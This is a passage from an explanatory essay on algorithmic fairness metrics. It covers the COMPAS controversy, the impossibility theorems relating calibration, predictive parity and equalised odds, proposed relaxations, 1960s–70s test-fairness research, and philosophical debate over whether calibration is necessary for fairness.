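| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label among those with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
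| Low-risk label among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| New arrest among those with a higher-risk label (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because they were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labeled higher-risk and less likely to be wrongly labeled low-risk.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong metric and argued for predictive parity, which COMPAS roughly satisfies. Precision was four points higher for Black defendants, so a higher-risk label was slightly more reliable for them. In a rejoinder called *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Anthony Flores and colleagues argued instead for calibration. They used logistic regression, a standard way to model how the chance of an outcome changes with a score, and found that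 a given COMPAS score meant about the same risk for both races. Educational and psychological testers had long accepted calibration as a standard for a fair test.

Some critics also thought ProPublica's cutoff was too low and preferred to count only the highest scores. Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at the higher cutoff. A higher cutoff also misses more people who will reoffend, and estimates of how much worse this is than a false alarm range from 2.6 to more than 15 times.

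ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed on the facts but disagreed about which measure of bias was right. Some of ProPublica's journalists later argued that developers could reduce the gap in errors if they prioritized fair outcomes, and that Northpointe's emphasis on calibration was therefore a choice.

The gap matters to defendants if a label affects their sentence. Chouldechova considers a rule under which everyone with a high-risk label gets the longest sentence the guidelines allow and everyone else gets the shortest. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the races is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. With ProPublica's figures and sentences a year apart, Black defendants in this group would serve 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants. If a high-risk label instead brought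 help, such as a place on a support programme, the same errors would favour Black defendants.

### Why equal precision leads to unequal errors

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in COMPAS was not a coincidence. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the outcome and (1 − p)N do not. If the software has a false negative rate of FNR, it correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) people, who are the true positives. If it has a false positive rate of FPR, it wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR people, who are the false positives.

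Precision determines the ratio between these two numbers. If precision is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives. In general,

false positives ÷ true positives = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Putting in the two counts and solving for the false positive rate gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This is an identity, so it holds for any yes-or-no predictions that select at least some people who have the outcome. It gives the right answers in the loan example:

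- Group A: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2, or 20%.
- Group B: (0.35/0.65) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.571 = 0.077, or 7.7%.

If precision and the false negative rate are equal in two groups, only the first factor can differ, and it depends only on the base rate. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. If COMPAS had a precision of 63% and a false negative rate of 28% for both Black and white defendants, its false positive rate would still be about 44% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Northpointe could close this gap only by letting precision or the false negative rate differ between them.

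Predictive parity and equalised odds can also both hold when base rates differ if precision is 100%, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. A very cautious lender could lend to 10 of the 50 repayers in group A, 7 of the 35 in group B and nobody who would default. It would satisfy both criteria, even though it would refuse 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group. Few lenders or courts could be this sure of every positive prediction.

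### The proof for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without assuming any threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They combined calibration within groups with two conditions on average scores, which are versions of equal false negative and false positive rates. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group. Balance for the negative class means the same for people who do not have it.

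Calibration means that if 50 people in a group score 0.8, 40 of them have the outcome. Their scores add up to 40 too. The same is true at every score, so the sum of all the scores in a group equals the number of people in it who have the outcome. If y is the average score of people who have the outcome and x is the average score of those who do not, then

py + (1 − p)x = p, which gives y = 1 − x(1 − p)/p.

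For a given base rate, this is a straight line on a graph of y against x. The loan example shows two such lines:

| | Base rate p | Line | Average score of defaulters (x) | Average score of repayers (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | y = 1 − x | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Group B | 35% | y = 1 − 1.86x | 0.25 | 0.54 |

The two balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so they must be at the same point on the graph. Both lines start at x = 0, y = 1 and fall at different rates, so they meet only there. At that point everyone who will default scores 0 and everyone who will repay scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and any point on them satisfies all three conditions. A lender could then simply give everyone the same score, equal to the base rate.

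These are the only two exceptions, and neither applied to COMPAS. The base rates differed, and by Northpointe's own analysis the tool's AUC was about 0.7. This means that a randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not in about 70% of such pairs, compared with 50% if scores were assigned at random.

The argument applies to any method of producing the scores. That includes software that uses race as an input, software that doesn't, software that assigns some scores at random, and a judge who estimates risk without a computer. Replacing COMPAS with human forecasts would therefore not avoid the conflict, although deciding bail on some basis other than predicted behaviour could.

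### What follows from the theorems

If calibration and both balance conditions are all necessary for fairness, then imperfect risk prediction is always somewhat unfair when base rates differ. Most people who use these metrics would rather give up one of the conditions than accept that conclusion.

But the theorems are consistent with a single metric being correct, since one of two contradictory claims can still be true. Fairness may require calibration, in which case gaps in error rates are unfortunate but not unfair, or it may require equal error rates, in which case calibration is only a matter of accuracy. Philosophers have argued for both views on moral grounds, which the mathematics doesn't settle. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way to resolve the conflict.

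A metric could also still serve as default evidence, which a company could rebut by showing, for example, that its tool is calibrated and that a gap in false positive rates accompanies different base rates. The theorems make such evidence less informative, however. An auditor who tests for all three conditions will nearly always find a violation, so a violation is weak evidence that a system is worse than its competitors.

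The proofs also don't show how large the conflict is. A gap of one percentage point in error rates violates equalised odds just as a gap of 20 does, but the people affected may not care about the smaller one.

### Allowing a small gap

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of the result. If a set of scores nearly satisfies all three conditions, either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) investigated how much flexibility there is in practice when the conditions need only be nearly satisfied.

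They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, because this combination has a simple formula. Suppose an auditor accepts a gap of up to γ in each of the three, and the base rates differ by d. If d is at least twice γ, the share of all combinations of false positive and false negative rates that are compatible with these limits is

4γ/d − 4γ²/d².

With the loan example's 15-point difference and a 5-point margin, this is 89%. But equal accuracy is much less demanding than equal precision, and the lender in that example already has it.

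When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with precision, they found no such formula and used a computer to count the possible combinations. As the margin rose from zero to 10 percentage points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. The count was highest when both base rates were near 50%. They suggest that a 5-point margin is often enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes enough when they differ by up to 20, though they are unsure how widely this applies.

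In the loan example, some set of decisions would meet a 5-point margin on all three measures, but the lender may not be able to find it. The lender could leave group A alone and lend to 85% of group B's repayers and 15% of its defaulters. Precision in group B would then be 75%, within 5 points of group A's 80%. But the lender now identifies only 57% of group B's repayers, and lending to more of group B at random would bring in too many defaulters. It would need much better information about group B.

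The same caution applies to the experiments. Bell and colleagues took five real datasets, including school exams in Ukraine and loans in Taiwan, and paired prediction tasks with sensitive traits in 32 ways. For each pair, they looked for a list of people whose selection would meet all three limits, with 30% of the selections wrong. They found at least one list length that worked for 29 of the 32 pairs. One of the failures was a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students. But the search used the actual outcomes, which a real decision maker does not have. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable model is a separate problem.

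So the theorems are less restrictive in practice than their usual summary suggests, especially when base rates are close. They are still restrictive when base rates are far apart or the available data predict poorly, which may be when people most want a fairness metric.

### Keeping calibration and relaxing the rest

Another option is to keep calibration exact and equalize only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that this is possible if the gap is not too large. The drawback of their method is that when nobody can improve predictions for the worse-served group, the best remaining option is to make predictions worse for the other group by withholding information about randomly chosen members.

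In the loan example, repayers average a score of 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B. The lender could lower the average for group A's repayers to 0.54 and keep the group's scores calibrated by picking about 76% of its applicants at random and replacing their scores with the group's base rate, 0.5. Nobody in group B would benefit, and the gap between the two groups' average scores for defaulters would grow from 0.07 to 0.21. Pleiss and colleagues call this approach fundamentally unsatisfactory because few practitioners would accept such randomness in health care or criminal justice. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

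Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, found that calibration and equal error rates can be combined with less sacrifice if the scores must be calibrated but only the decisions must have equal error rates. They proved that decisions can come from applying a given threshold to calibrated scores exactly when, in each group, the share of people who have the outcome is at least as high as the threshold among those selected and below it among those rejected.

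The lottery that gave the lender equalised odds meets these conditions at a threshold of 0.5. In group A, about 80% of applicants given loans and 32% of those refused would repay, compared with 68% and 20% in group B. The lender could score each applicant with the share for their group and loan decision. These scores would be calibrated, and lending to everyone above 0.5 would give equal error rates.

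This is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, because repayers in group A would still have a higher average score than those in group B, 0.61 compared with 0.49. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's identity, because precision is now 80% in one group and 68% in the other. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that their approach sacrifices predictive parity.

When they applied a more refined version of the method to the COMPAS data, with a threshold of 0.54, it removed the gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. They also tested it on US survey data, predicting who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Using the most accurate scores, a lender would approve 79.5% of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1% of those with less. The method brought both figures to 72.7%, and the measure of the lender's losses rose only from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving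 sensitive information out of the data, a common way to try to avoid discrimination, was worse for both the lender and creditworthy applicants. The two approval rates fell to 60.3% and 51.8%, and the losses rose to 0.591, although the lender would also approve fewer people who could not pay.

The equality depends on the threshold. If the lender in the loan example raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, nobody in group B would get a loan, because the highest score there is now 0.68. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that the method needs a human decision maker to apply the threshold mechanically, which may not be acceptable in practice. A judge who looks at the score and then weighs other evidence could reintroduce the gap. The same survey describes systems that decide only some cases and pass difficult ones to a person. The software can meet all the criteria on the cases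 it decides if the base rates among them are equal, but the theorems still apply to the combined decisions of the software and the person.

Another option is to weaken calibration itself. A condition called Spanning requires only that a group's base rate lies between its members' lowest and highest scores. This rules out software that rates every member of a group as riskier than the group's average. Spanning is compatible with equalised odds even when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. For instance, the lender could run its lottery and give everyone who gets a loan 0.8 and everyone else 0.2. Both base rates lie between these scores, and the error rates are equal. But a score of 0.8 would mean an 80% chance of repayment in group A and a 68% chance in group B, which is what calibration is supposed to prevent. Spanning is also easy to satisfy, since giving one person in each group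 a score of 0 and another a score of 1 is enough. It is plausible as a minimum requirement but provides little of what people want from calibration.

### Demographic parity with equalised odds

Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. A group's selection rate is the sum of its true positives and false positives, divided by its size:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR,

where TPR is the true positive rate. If two groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates differ by

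(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would default, so the software might as well choose at random. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this conclusion and illustrate it with a bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 applicants with long work histories, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 younger workers. The bank can satisfy both metrics by preselecting 30% of the repayers and 30% of the others in each group, as a lottery would.

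The formula also shows that the conflict grows as predictions become more accurate. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the gap in selection rates is as large as the difference in base rates. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre recommend that organisations check the base rates before relying on demographic parity. This is sensible, but organisations often choose demographic parity because they have no reliable record of outcomes, and without one they can't calculate the base rates.

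### How predictive parity can favour weaker applicants

Satisfying only one criterion can still produce strange results. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, 2022) examines which decisions most benefit a decision maker who must satisfy predictive parity. Sometimes the best rule sets a minimum score for each group. In other cases, it sets a maximum score for one group, so the decision maker selects the least promising people in that group and rejects the most promising.

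For example, suppose a lender profits from any loan with more than a 50% chance of repayment. Group C has 100 applicants, each with a 70% chance of repaying. Group D has 50 applicants with a 90% chance and 50 with a 60% chance. Without a fairness requirement, the lender would lend to all 200. But 75% of the loans to group D would be repaid, compared with 70% in group C, which violates predictive parity.

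The lender cannot raise precision in group C, because everyone there is equally likely to repay. It has to lower precision in group D, and the most profitable way is to refuse 25 of the 50 best applicants. Everyone with a 60% chance of repaying still gets a loan. Predictive parity now holds, but 25 people have been refused loans because they were too likely to repay, and nobody has benefited.

Baumann also examined a stricter requirement, under which the share of rejected people who have the outcome must be equal across groups as well. The best rules are then more complicated and treat people unfairly within every group but one. This is a serious problem for using predictive parity as a target, but a smaller one for using it as a measurement, since an auditor who only calculates precision gives the lender no reason to refuse its best applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*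 (Baumann, 2025) argues that a fairness requirement may not be appropriate if it leaves some people significantly worse off.

### The search for a fair test in the 1960s and 1970s

Researchers had reached many of these results decades earlier, while trying to define a fair test for college admissions and jobs. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prompted people to ask whether standard tests discriminated against Black applicants.

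T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed the first formal measure, which used a regression line to predict students' later grades from their test scores. Cleary called a test biased against a group if the line for all students consistently predicted grades that were too low for that group. The idea is close to calibration, and the lender in the loan example would pass because its scores mean the same thing in both groups. Cleary compared admissions test scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

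Robert Thorndike objected that a test could satisfy this definition and still select too few people from a group with lower scores. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. The lender doesn't meet this standard, because it makes 50 loans in group A, where 50 people would repay, but only 25 in group B, where 35 would. Thorndike also thought fairness depended on how an institution used a test, so the same test could be fair with one cutoff and unfair with another.

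In 1971, Richard Darlington restated each of the competing definitions as a rule for how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Let g be the correlation between group membership and later success, and v the correlation between test scores and later success. The table shows the correlation between test scores and group membership that each definition allows if g = 0.2 and v = 0.5.

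| Definition | Permitted correlation between score and group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | g/v | 0.4 |
| Thorndike's | g | 0.2 |
| No direct effect of group on score, given later success | g × v | 0.1 |
| No correlation at all | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that the definitions of Cleary and Thorndike conflict unless the test predicts success perfectly (v = 1) or success does not vary with group (g = 0). These are essentially the two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found 45 years later. Oddly, under Cleary's definition, a test that predicts success less well may correlate more strongly with group membership and still count as fair. Thorndike's definition lies between the first and third, but Darlington did not expect it to settle the matter, because psychometricians were "not in the habit of agreeing on important definitions or theorems by compromise".

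In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed the definition of fairness now called equal opportunity, and Robert Linn described predictive parity without endorsing it. In 1976, a journal of educational measurement devoted an issue to the subject. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered equalised odds, but argued that requiring parity between groups was unworkable and could legitimise the discrimination it was meant to correct. They wanted institutions to state how much they valued each result, including equal opportunity for disadvantaged people, and then choose the policy with the highest expected value.

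Others had also come to think that the definitions expressed different values and that no one could use statistics to choose between them. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on formal definitions of a fair test seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue. Some researchers turned to the narrower problem of whether people of equal ability from different groups had the same chance of answering a particular question correctly. In 2001, Cole looked back on about 30 years of work and concluded that it had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

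## Whether calibration is the one thing fairness requires

The impossibility theorems show that an imperfect predictor must usually violate some fairness metric, but not that the violation is unfair. Some philosophers think that most violations are not unfair, and that calibration within groups is the only common metric that is plausibly necessary for fairness. If they are right, the conflict between metrics largely disappears. A lender would have to make sure that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of repayment in both groups, but a gap in error rates would not by itself be unfair.

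### People, coins and rooms

The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). It has three premises:

1. If a metric is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin flips is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm violates ten of the eleven metrics that Hedden considers, all except calibration within groups.

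It follows that the ten are not necessary for fairness. By unfairness, Hedden means unfairness to individuals because of the group they belong to.

In the example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm reads each person's label, assigns that number as their score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, which is unrelated to the label. No other method could be expected to predict better.

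Suppose there are 20 people in each room and the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| Room and label | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| A, 0.125 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| B, 0.6 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B, 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The scores are calibrated, since 9 of the 12 people who score 0.75 get heads, and the proportion of heads matches the score for the other labels too. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but all the other metrics differ between them.

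| Metric | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
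| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

People in room B are twice as likely to get a wrong prediction, but nobody has treated them differently because of their room.

This is more surprising because the base rates are equal, so the impossibility theorems do not apply. Giving all 40 people a score of 0.5 would satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, but that would require ignoring the labels, which would make the predictions worse without making them fairer to anyone.

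One might object that nothing important depends on a coin flip. Hedden replies that we could attach prizes and penalties to the predictions and outcomes, and still no one would be treated unfairly for being in a particular room.

A more serious objection is that rooms are not like races. Hedden agrees that rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect what people are like, but replies that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all fair algorithms. The argument is therefore strong against the claim that every fair system has equal error rates, but much weaker against narrower claims, such as the claim that systems need equal error rates across races. Some replies to Hedden defend such narrower claims.

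The example also doesn't test calibration, because the scores are the true chances and so could not have been miscalibrated. Hedden recognises that calibration is only the one metric his example doesn't rule out, and that a separate argument is needed to show that fairness requires it.

### Clear and borderline cases

The coin reader makes more mistakes in room B because everyone there is a borderline case. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is harder to predict than one that lands heads 12.5% of the time. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel had already made this point about real decisions in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). In their view, a fair decision maker applies the same standard to everyone, so its fairness depends on how it treats people close to the threshold. Error rates also depend on how many people are far from the threshold, which can differ between groups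 for reasons unrelated to the decision maker. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Their standard is a single threshold for everyone, which they derive from costs and benefits. Suppose that detaining a defendant before trial costs society c and preventing a violent crime is worth b. If a defendant has a chance r of committing such a crime, the expected net benefit of detention is rb − c, which is positive when

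r > c/b.

If the benefit of preventing a crime is four times the harm of detention, the threshold is 25%. As long as that benefit and harm are the same for everyone, the threshold doesn't depend on the defendant's race.

In the Florida data on COMPAS, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If judges detained everyone whose risk was above 25%, Black defendants would have a higher false positive rate. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the optimal way to equalise the rates is to detain white defendants whose risk is above 17% and Black defendants whose risk is above 31%. (Their text swaps the two thresholds, but their explanation of who is harmed fits only this order.) Judges would then detain some white defendants who are less dangerous than Black defendants they release. Releasing these higher-risk defendants could also harm Black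 communities, because most victims of violent crime know the offender. According to a later version of the paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, an unsuccessful 2019 bill in Idaho would have required equal error rates in pretrial tools.

The same data are a problem for the argument that requiring equal error rates gives decision makers a reason to collect better information about the group with more errors. Corbett-Davies and Goel's risk estimates were already about equally informative for both races, with an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They could equalise the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but this reduced the AUC for that group to 0.57, which is barely better than chance.

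A false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. If the police started arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences and judges released them all before trial, the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop. The same number of people would be wrongly detained, but they would be a smaller share of a larger group.

All this assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that mistakes do equal harm whoever suffers them. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant may do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds. Equal standards can produce unequal error rates, but an auditor who finds unequal rates still has to check whether that is the cause.

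### Why calibration might be necessary

Hedden's positive argument for calibration is that if scores are miscalibrated, the same score is evidence of different things in different groups. With COMPAS, for example, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five, so a judge who treats a seven the same for both sexes holds women to a stricter standard. Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), argues that calibration matters because miscalibration reliably leads to unjustified differences in treatment. Long also suggests that equal false positive rates may seem important partly because they sound like calibration.

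COMPAS overstated women's risk because its scores did not take sex into account. Some places, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women to avoid this. Calibration can therefore conflict with the idea that fair software should ignore protected traits. Hedden imagines unlabeled coins in two rooms, where we know only that the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. The only way to calibrate the scores is to base them on the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership, though the law may not let a lender use it.

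Fairness may also require something weaker than calibration within groups. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, calls it predictive equity when a given score corresponds to the same rate of outcomes in each group, even if that rate differs from the score. If half of the defendants who score 0.8 reoffend in both groups, the scores satisfy predictive equity but are not calibrated. Hedden thinks fairness may support only this weaker condition. Stewart points out that these defendants could still complain that the score treats all of them too harshly. The weaker condition even allows scores that rank people in the wrong order. If the lender in the loan example swapped its scores, giving 0.2 to the safest applicants and 0.8 to the riskiest, each score would still correspond to the same rate of outcomes in both groups.

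### How a calibrated lender can discriminate

Even full calibration is not enough for fairness. Suppose the lender in the loan example keeps its software for group A but stops looking at individual records in group B. It gives all 100 members of group B a score of 0.35, the group's base rate.

| Group B | With individual records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 25 people at 0.8, 75 at 0.2 | 100 people at 0.35 |
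| Share who would repay at each score | 80% and 20% | 35% |
| Loans at a threshold of 0.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Creditworthy people refused | 15 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases. But without individual records, nobody in group B gets a loan, including 20 creditworthy people who would have got one before.

A lender could discriminate against a racial group using calibrated scores that don't take race into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank whose Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, the bank can score people by postcode alone, refuse nearly all its Black applicants and still have calibrated scores. It would lose profitable customers, but it could use the scores to justify its decisions. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing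 loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity would both flag this kind of lender, because hardly anyone in one group gets a loan. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss it. Long accepts that calibration is not sufficient, since people can complain if a procedure exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary. One could also require lenders to use the relevant information they have, but an auditor couldn't tell from the scores and outcomes alone what information was available.

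### Whether people are like coins

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the coin example shows that none of the ten metrics is a requirement for every fair prediction, but they deny that the example applies to most machine learning. One can measure a coin's chance of landing heads by flipping it a thousand times, but a court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, so software estimates a defendant's risk from what similar people did.

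They think this difference matters morally. A car insurer could set a customer's price using only that customer's driving record, or using the records of other people of the same age and sex. The second method seems to make customers pay for what others did. In interviews by Reuben Binns and colleagues, some people accepted predictions based on a person's own past but objected to predictions based on other people. Many philosophers similarly argue that we have a duty to treat people as individuals.

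Viganò and colleagues do not consider this duty absolute. A doctor in an emergency should use statistics about similar patients if doing so makes the patient more likely to survive. But they argue that predictions based on other people need a justification, and that the justification might include spreading the harm of mistakes proportionately across groups. Proportionality might require equalised odds or another of the ten metrics.

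This shows only that one of the metrics could be necessary for such predictions. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which one, and Hertweck's (2023) summary of the paper describes the question as undetermined. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer doubts their starting point, that there is a clear difference between the two kinds of prediction, because judging drivers by their own past also relies on a generalisation. Viganò and colleagues reply that a generalisation about one person over time still differs from one about many people.

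Hedden's paper also has a second version of the example, which is harder for defenders of equal error rates to answer. Suppose software predicts loan repayment from data on thousands of past borrowers, and its scores are calibrated. Someone then sends the applicants to two rooms at random. If more of the borderline applicants end up in room B, error rates will differ between the rooms, although nobody's room affected their score. So even predictions based on other people can violate the ten metrics without being unfair to anyone because of their room. Defenders of equal error rates would have to explain why they matter for races but not for rooms. They might point to the history of racial discrimination, but they couldn't rely on the difference between people and coins.

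### Error rates and the value of mistakes

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates in another way. According to *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022), she argues that equal predictive accuracy is mainly relevant to what a decision maker should believe, not to what they should do. A decision maker must also weigh one kind of mistake against the other. It would be unfair for a court to jail many harmless Black defendants to catch a few dangerous ones while making the opposite trade-off for white defendants.

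Hellman therefore considers the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. By ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, which suggests a large difference in how much the tool's users value each group's freedom. But in the coin example, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the algorithm uses the same threshold for everyone. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, which is consistent with Hedden's argument.

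David Gray Grant takes a stronger position in his 2023 paper *Equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness*. Anyone who holds that every fair algorithm must satisfy equalised odds has to say either that the coin reader is unfair or that the requirement does not apply to it.

### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva argues that calibration is not necessary either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) discusses an example in which an algorithm scores drivers' risk using only their credit records. The four groups in the table are the same size.

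| Drivers | Score | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 5% | 3.75% |
| Young, bad credit | 10% | 3.75% |
| Old, good credit | 5% | 2.5% |
| Old, bad credit | 10% | 5% |

The same score means different things for young and old drivers. Old drivers who score 5% are safer than young drivers with that score, while old drivers who score 10% are more dangerous than young drivers who score 10%. Eva thinks these differences cancel out, so the algorithm is fair to both age groups.

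Eva's alternative is base rate tracking, which requires that

average score in group A − average score in group B = base rate in group A − base rate in group B.

The idea is that any difference in how an algorithm treats two groups must match a difference between the groups. The algorithm for drivers meets this requirement, because both age groups have an average score of 7.5% and an average risk of 3.75%.

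The coin example cannot refute base rate tracking, because calibration within groups guarantees it. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate. Base rate tracking is therefore weaker than calibration, which makes it a safer candidate for a condition that every fair algorithm must satisfy. But it still permits a lot of unfairness. The lender in the loan example could randomly shuffle group B's scores. The average would still be 0.35, but the group's 25 loans would go to people chosen by chance.

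Hu also doubts that the algorithm for drivers is fair. Credit records don't help predict risk among young drivers, yet those with bad credit receive double the score of the others. The algorithm is also too generous to old drivers with bad credit, which is little comfort to old drivers with good credit.

### Film recommendations and parole

Loi and Heitz argue that fairness requires calibration in some uses of a score but not others. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, as the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. Roughly, this means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, when such treatment would leave the group worse off if it happened often, or when it comes from hostility or a belief that the group is inferior.

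Their example of a case that requires calibration is a website that tells users how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth +1 to people who enjoy it and −1 to people who don't, and not watching is worth 0. If someone has a probability p of enjoying a film, the expected value of watching it is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it is worth watching if p is above 0.5. Suppose the website gives women the true probabilities but gives men inaccurate ones. Men will then watch some films they probably won't like and miss some they probably would. They will be worse off unless the errors never move a score across 0.5.

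Equal error rates would not solve this problem. Men and women might choose equally many films that they should have skipped, but the men's films might each have a 10% chance of being enjoyable and the women's a 40% chance. The expected loss from each mistake would then be 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

Their other example is a judge who decides on parole using "high risk" and "low risk" labels, with separate thresholds for men and women that make the error rates equal. Because the base rates differ, a label cannot be equally reliable for both sexes, so the labels are not calibrated. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. They conclude that there is no discrimination, because men and women who would not reoffend suffer the same harm on average.

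The film example is convincing because users rely on the scores to make choices for themselves. The parole example is weaker because the harm is equal only among people who would not reoffend. If 50% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, and the judge detains 20% of the others in each group, the judge wrongly detains 10 in every 100 men and 16 in every 100 women. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that other ways of counting harm could lead to different requirements.

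Their conclusion is also closer to Hedden's than it first appears. A two-level label is equally reliable across groups only if its precision and negative predictive value are both equal across groups, and Hedden rejects both requirements. The detailed risk scores behind the labels could still be calibrated.

### Everyone belongs to many groups

The people in Hedden's example belong to one room each and have no other traits. The usual defence of calibration is that calibrated scores mean the same thing for people in different groups, and Hu argues that examples like Hedden's hide a problem with this defence. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large groups has a score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

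| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, because 80% of Black people and 80% of white people have the outcome. They are also calibrated by age, and for every combination of race and age. But they are not calibrated by sex, because 92.5% of men and 67.5% of women have the outcome.

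Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her score suggests an 80% chance of the outcome if we think of her as a white person or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we use all three traits. This is the reference class problem, a long-standing puzzle in probability theory. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to that person.

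A judge who knows that scores are calibrated by race therefore doesn't know what a score means for a particular defendant, unless race is the right way to group everyone. Hu adds that if we had a method for finding the right group for each person, we could look up that group's rate and would not need the reassurance of calibration.

One could reply that calibration concerns only averages, so a randomly chosen Black person and a randomly chosen white person with the same score have the same chance of the outcome. Hu thinks this offers little comfort to the individuals being scored. Hu also rejects Hedden's idea that miscalibration treats someone unfairly because of their group. Emily's score is too high, but we cannot tell from the statistics whether this is because she is a woman, a young woman or a white woman.

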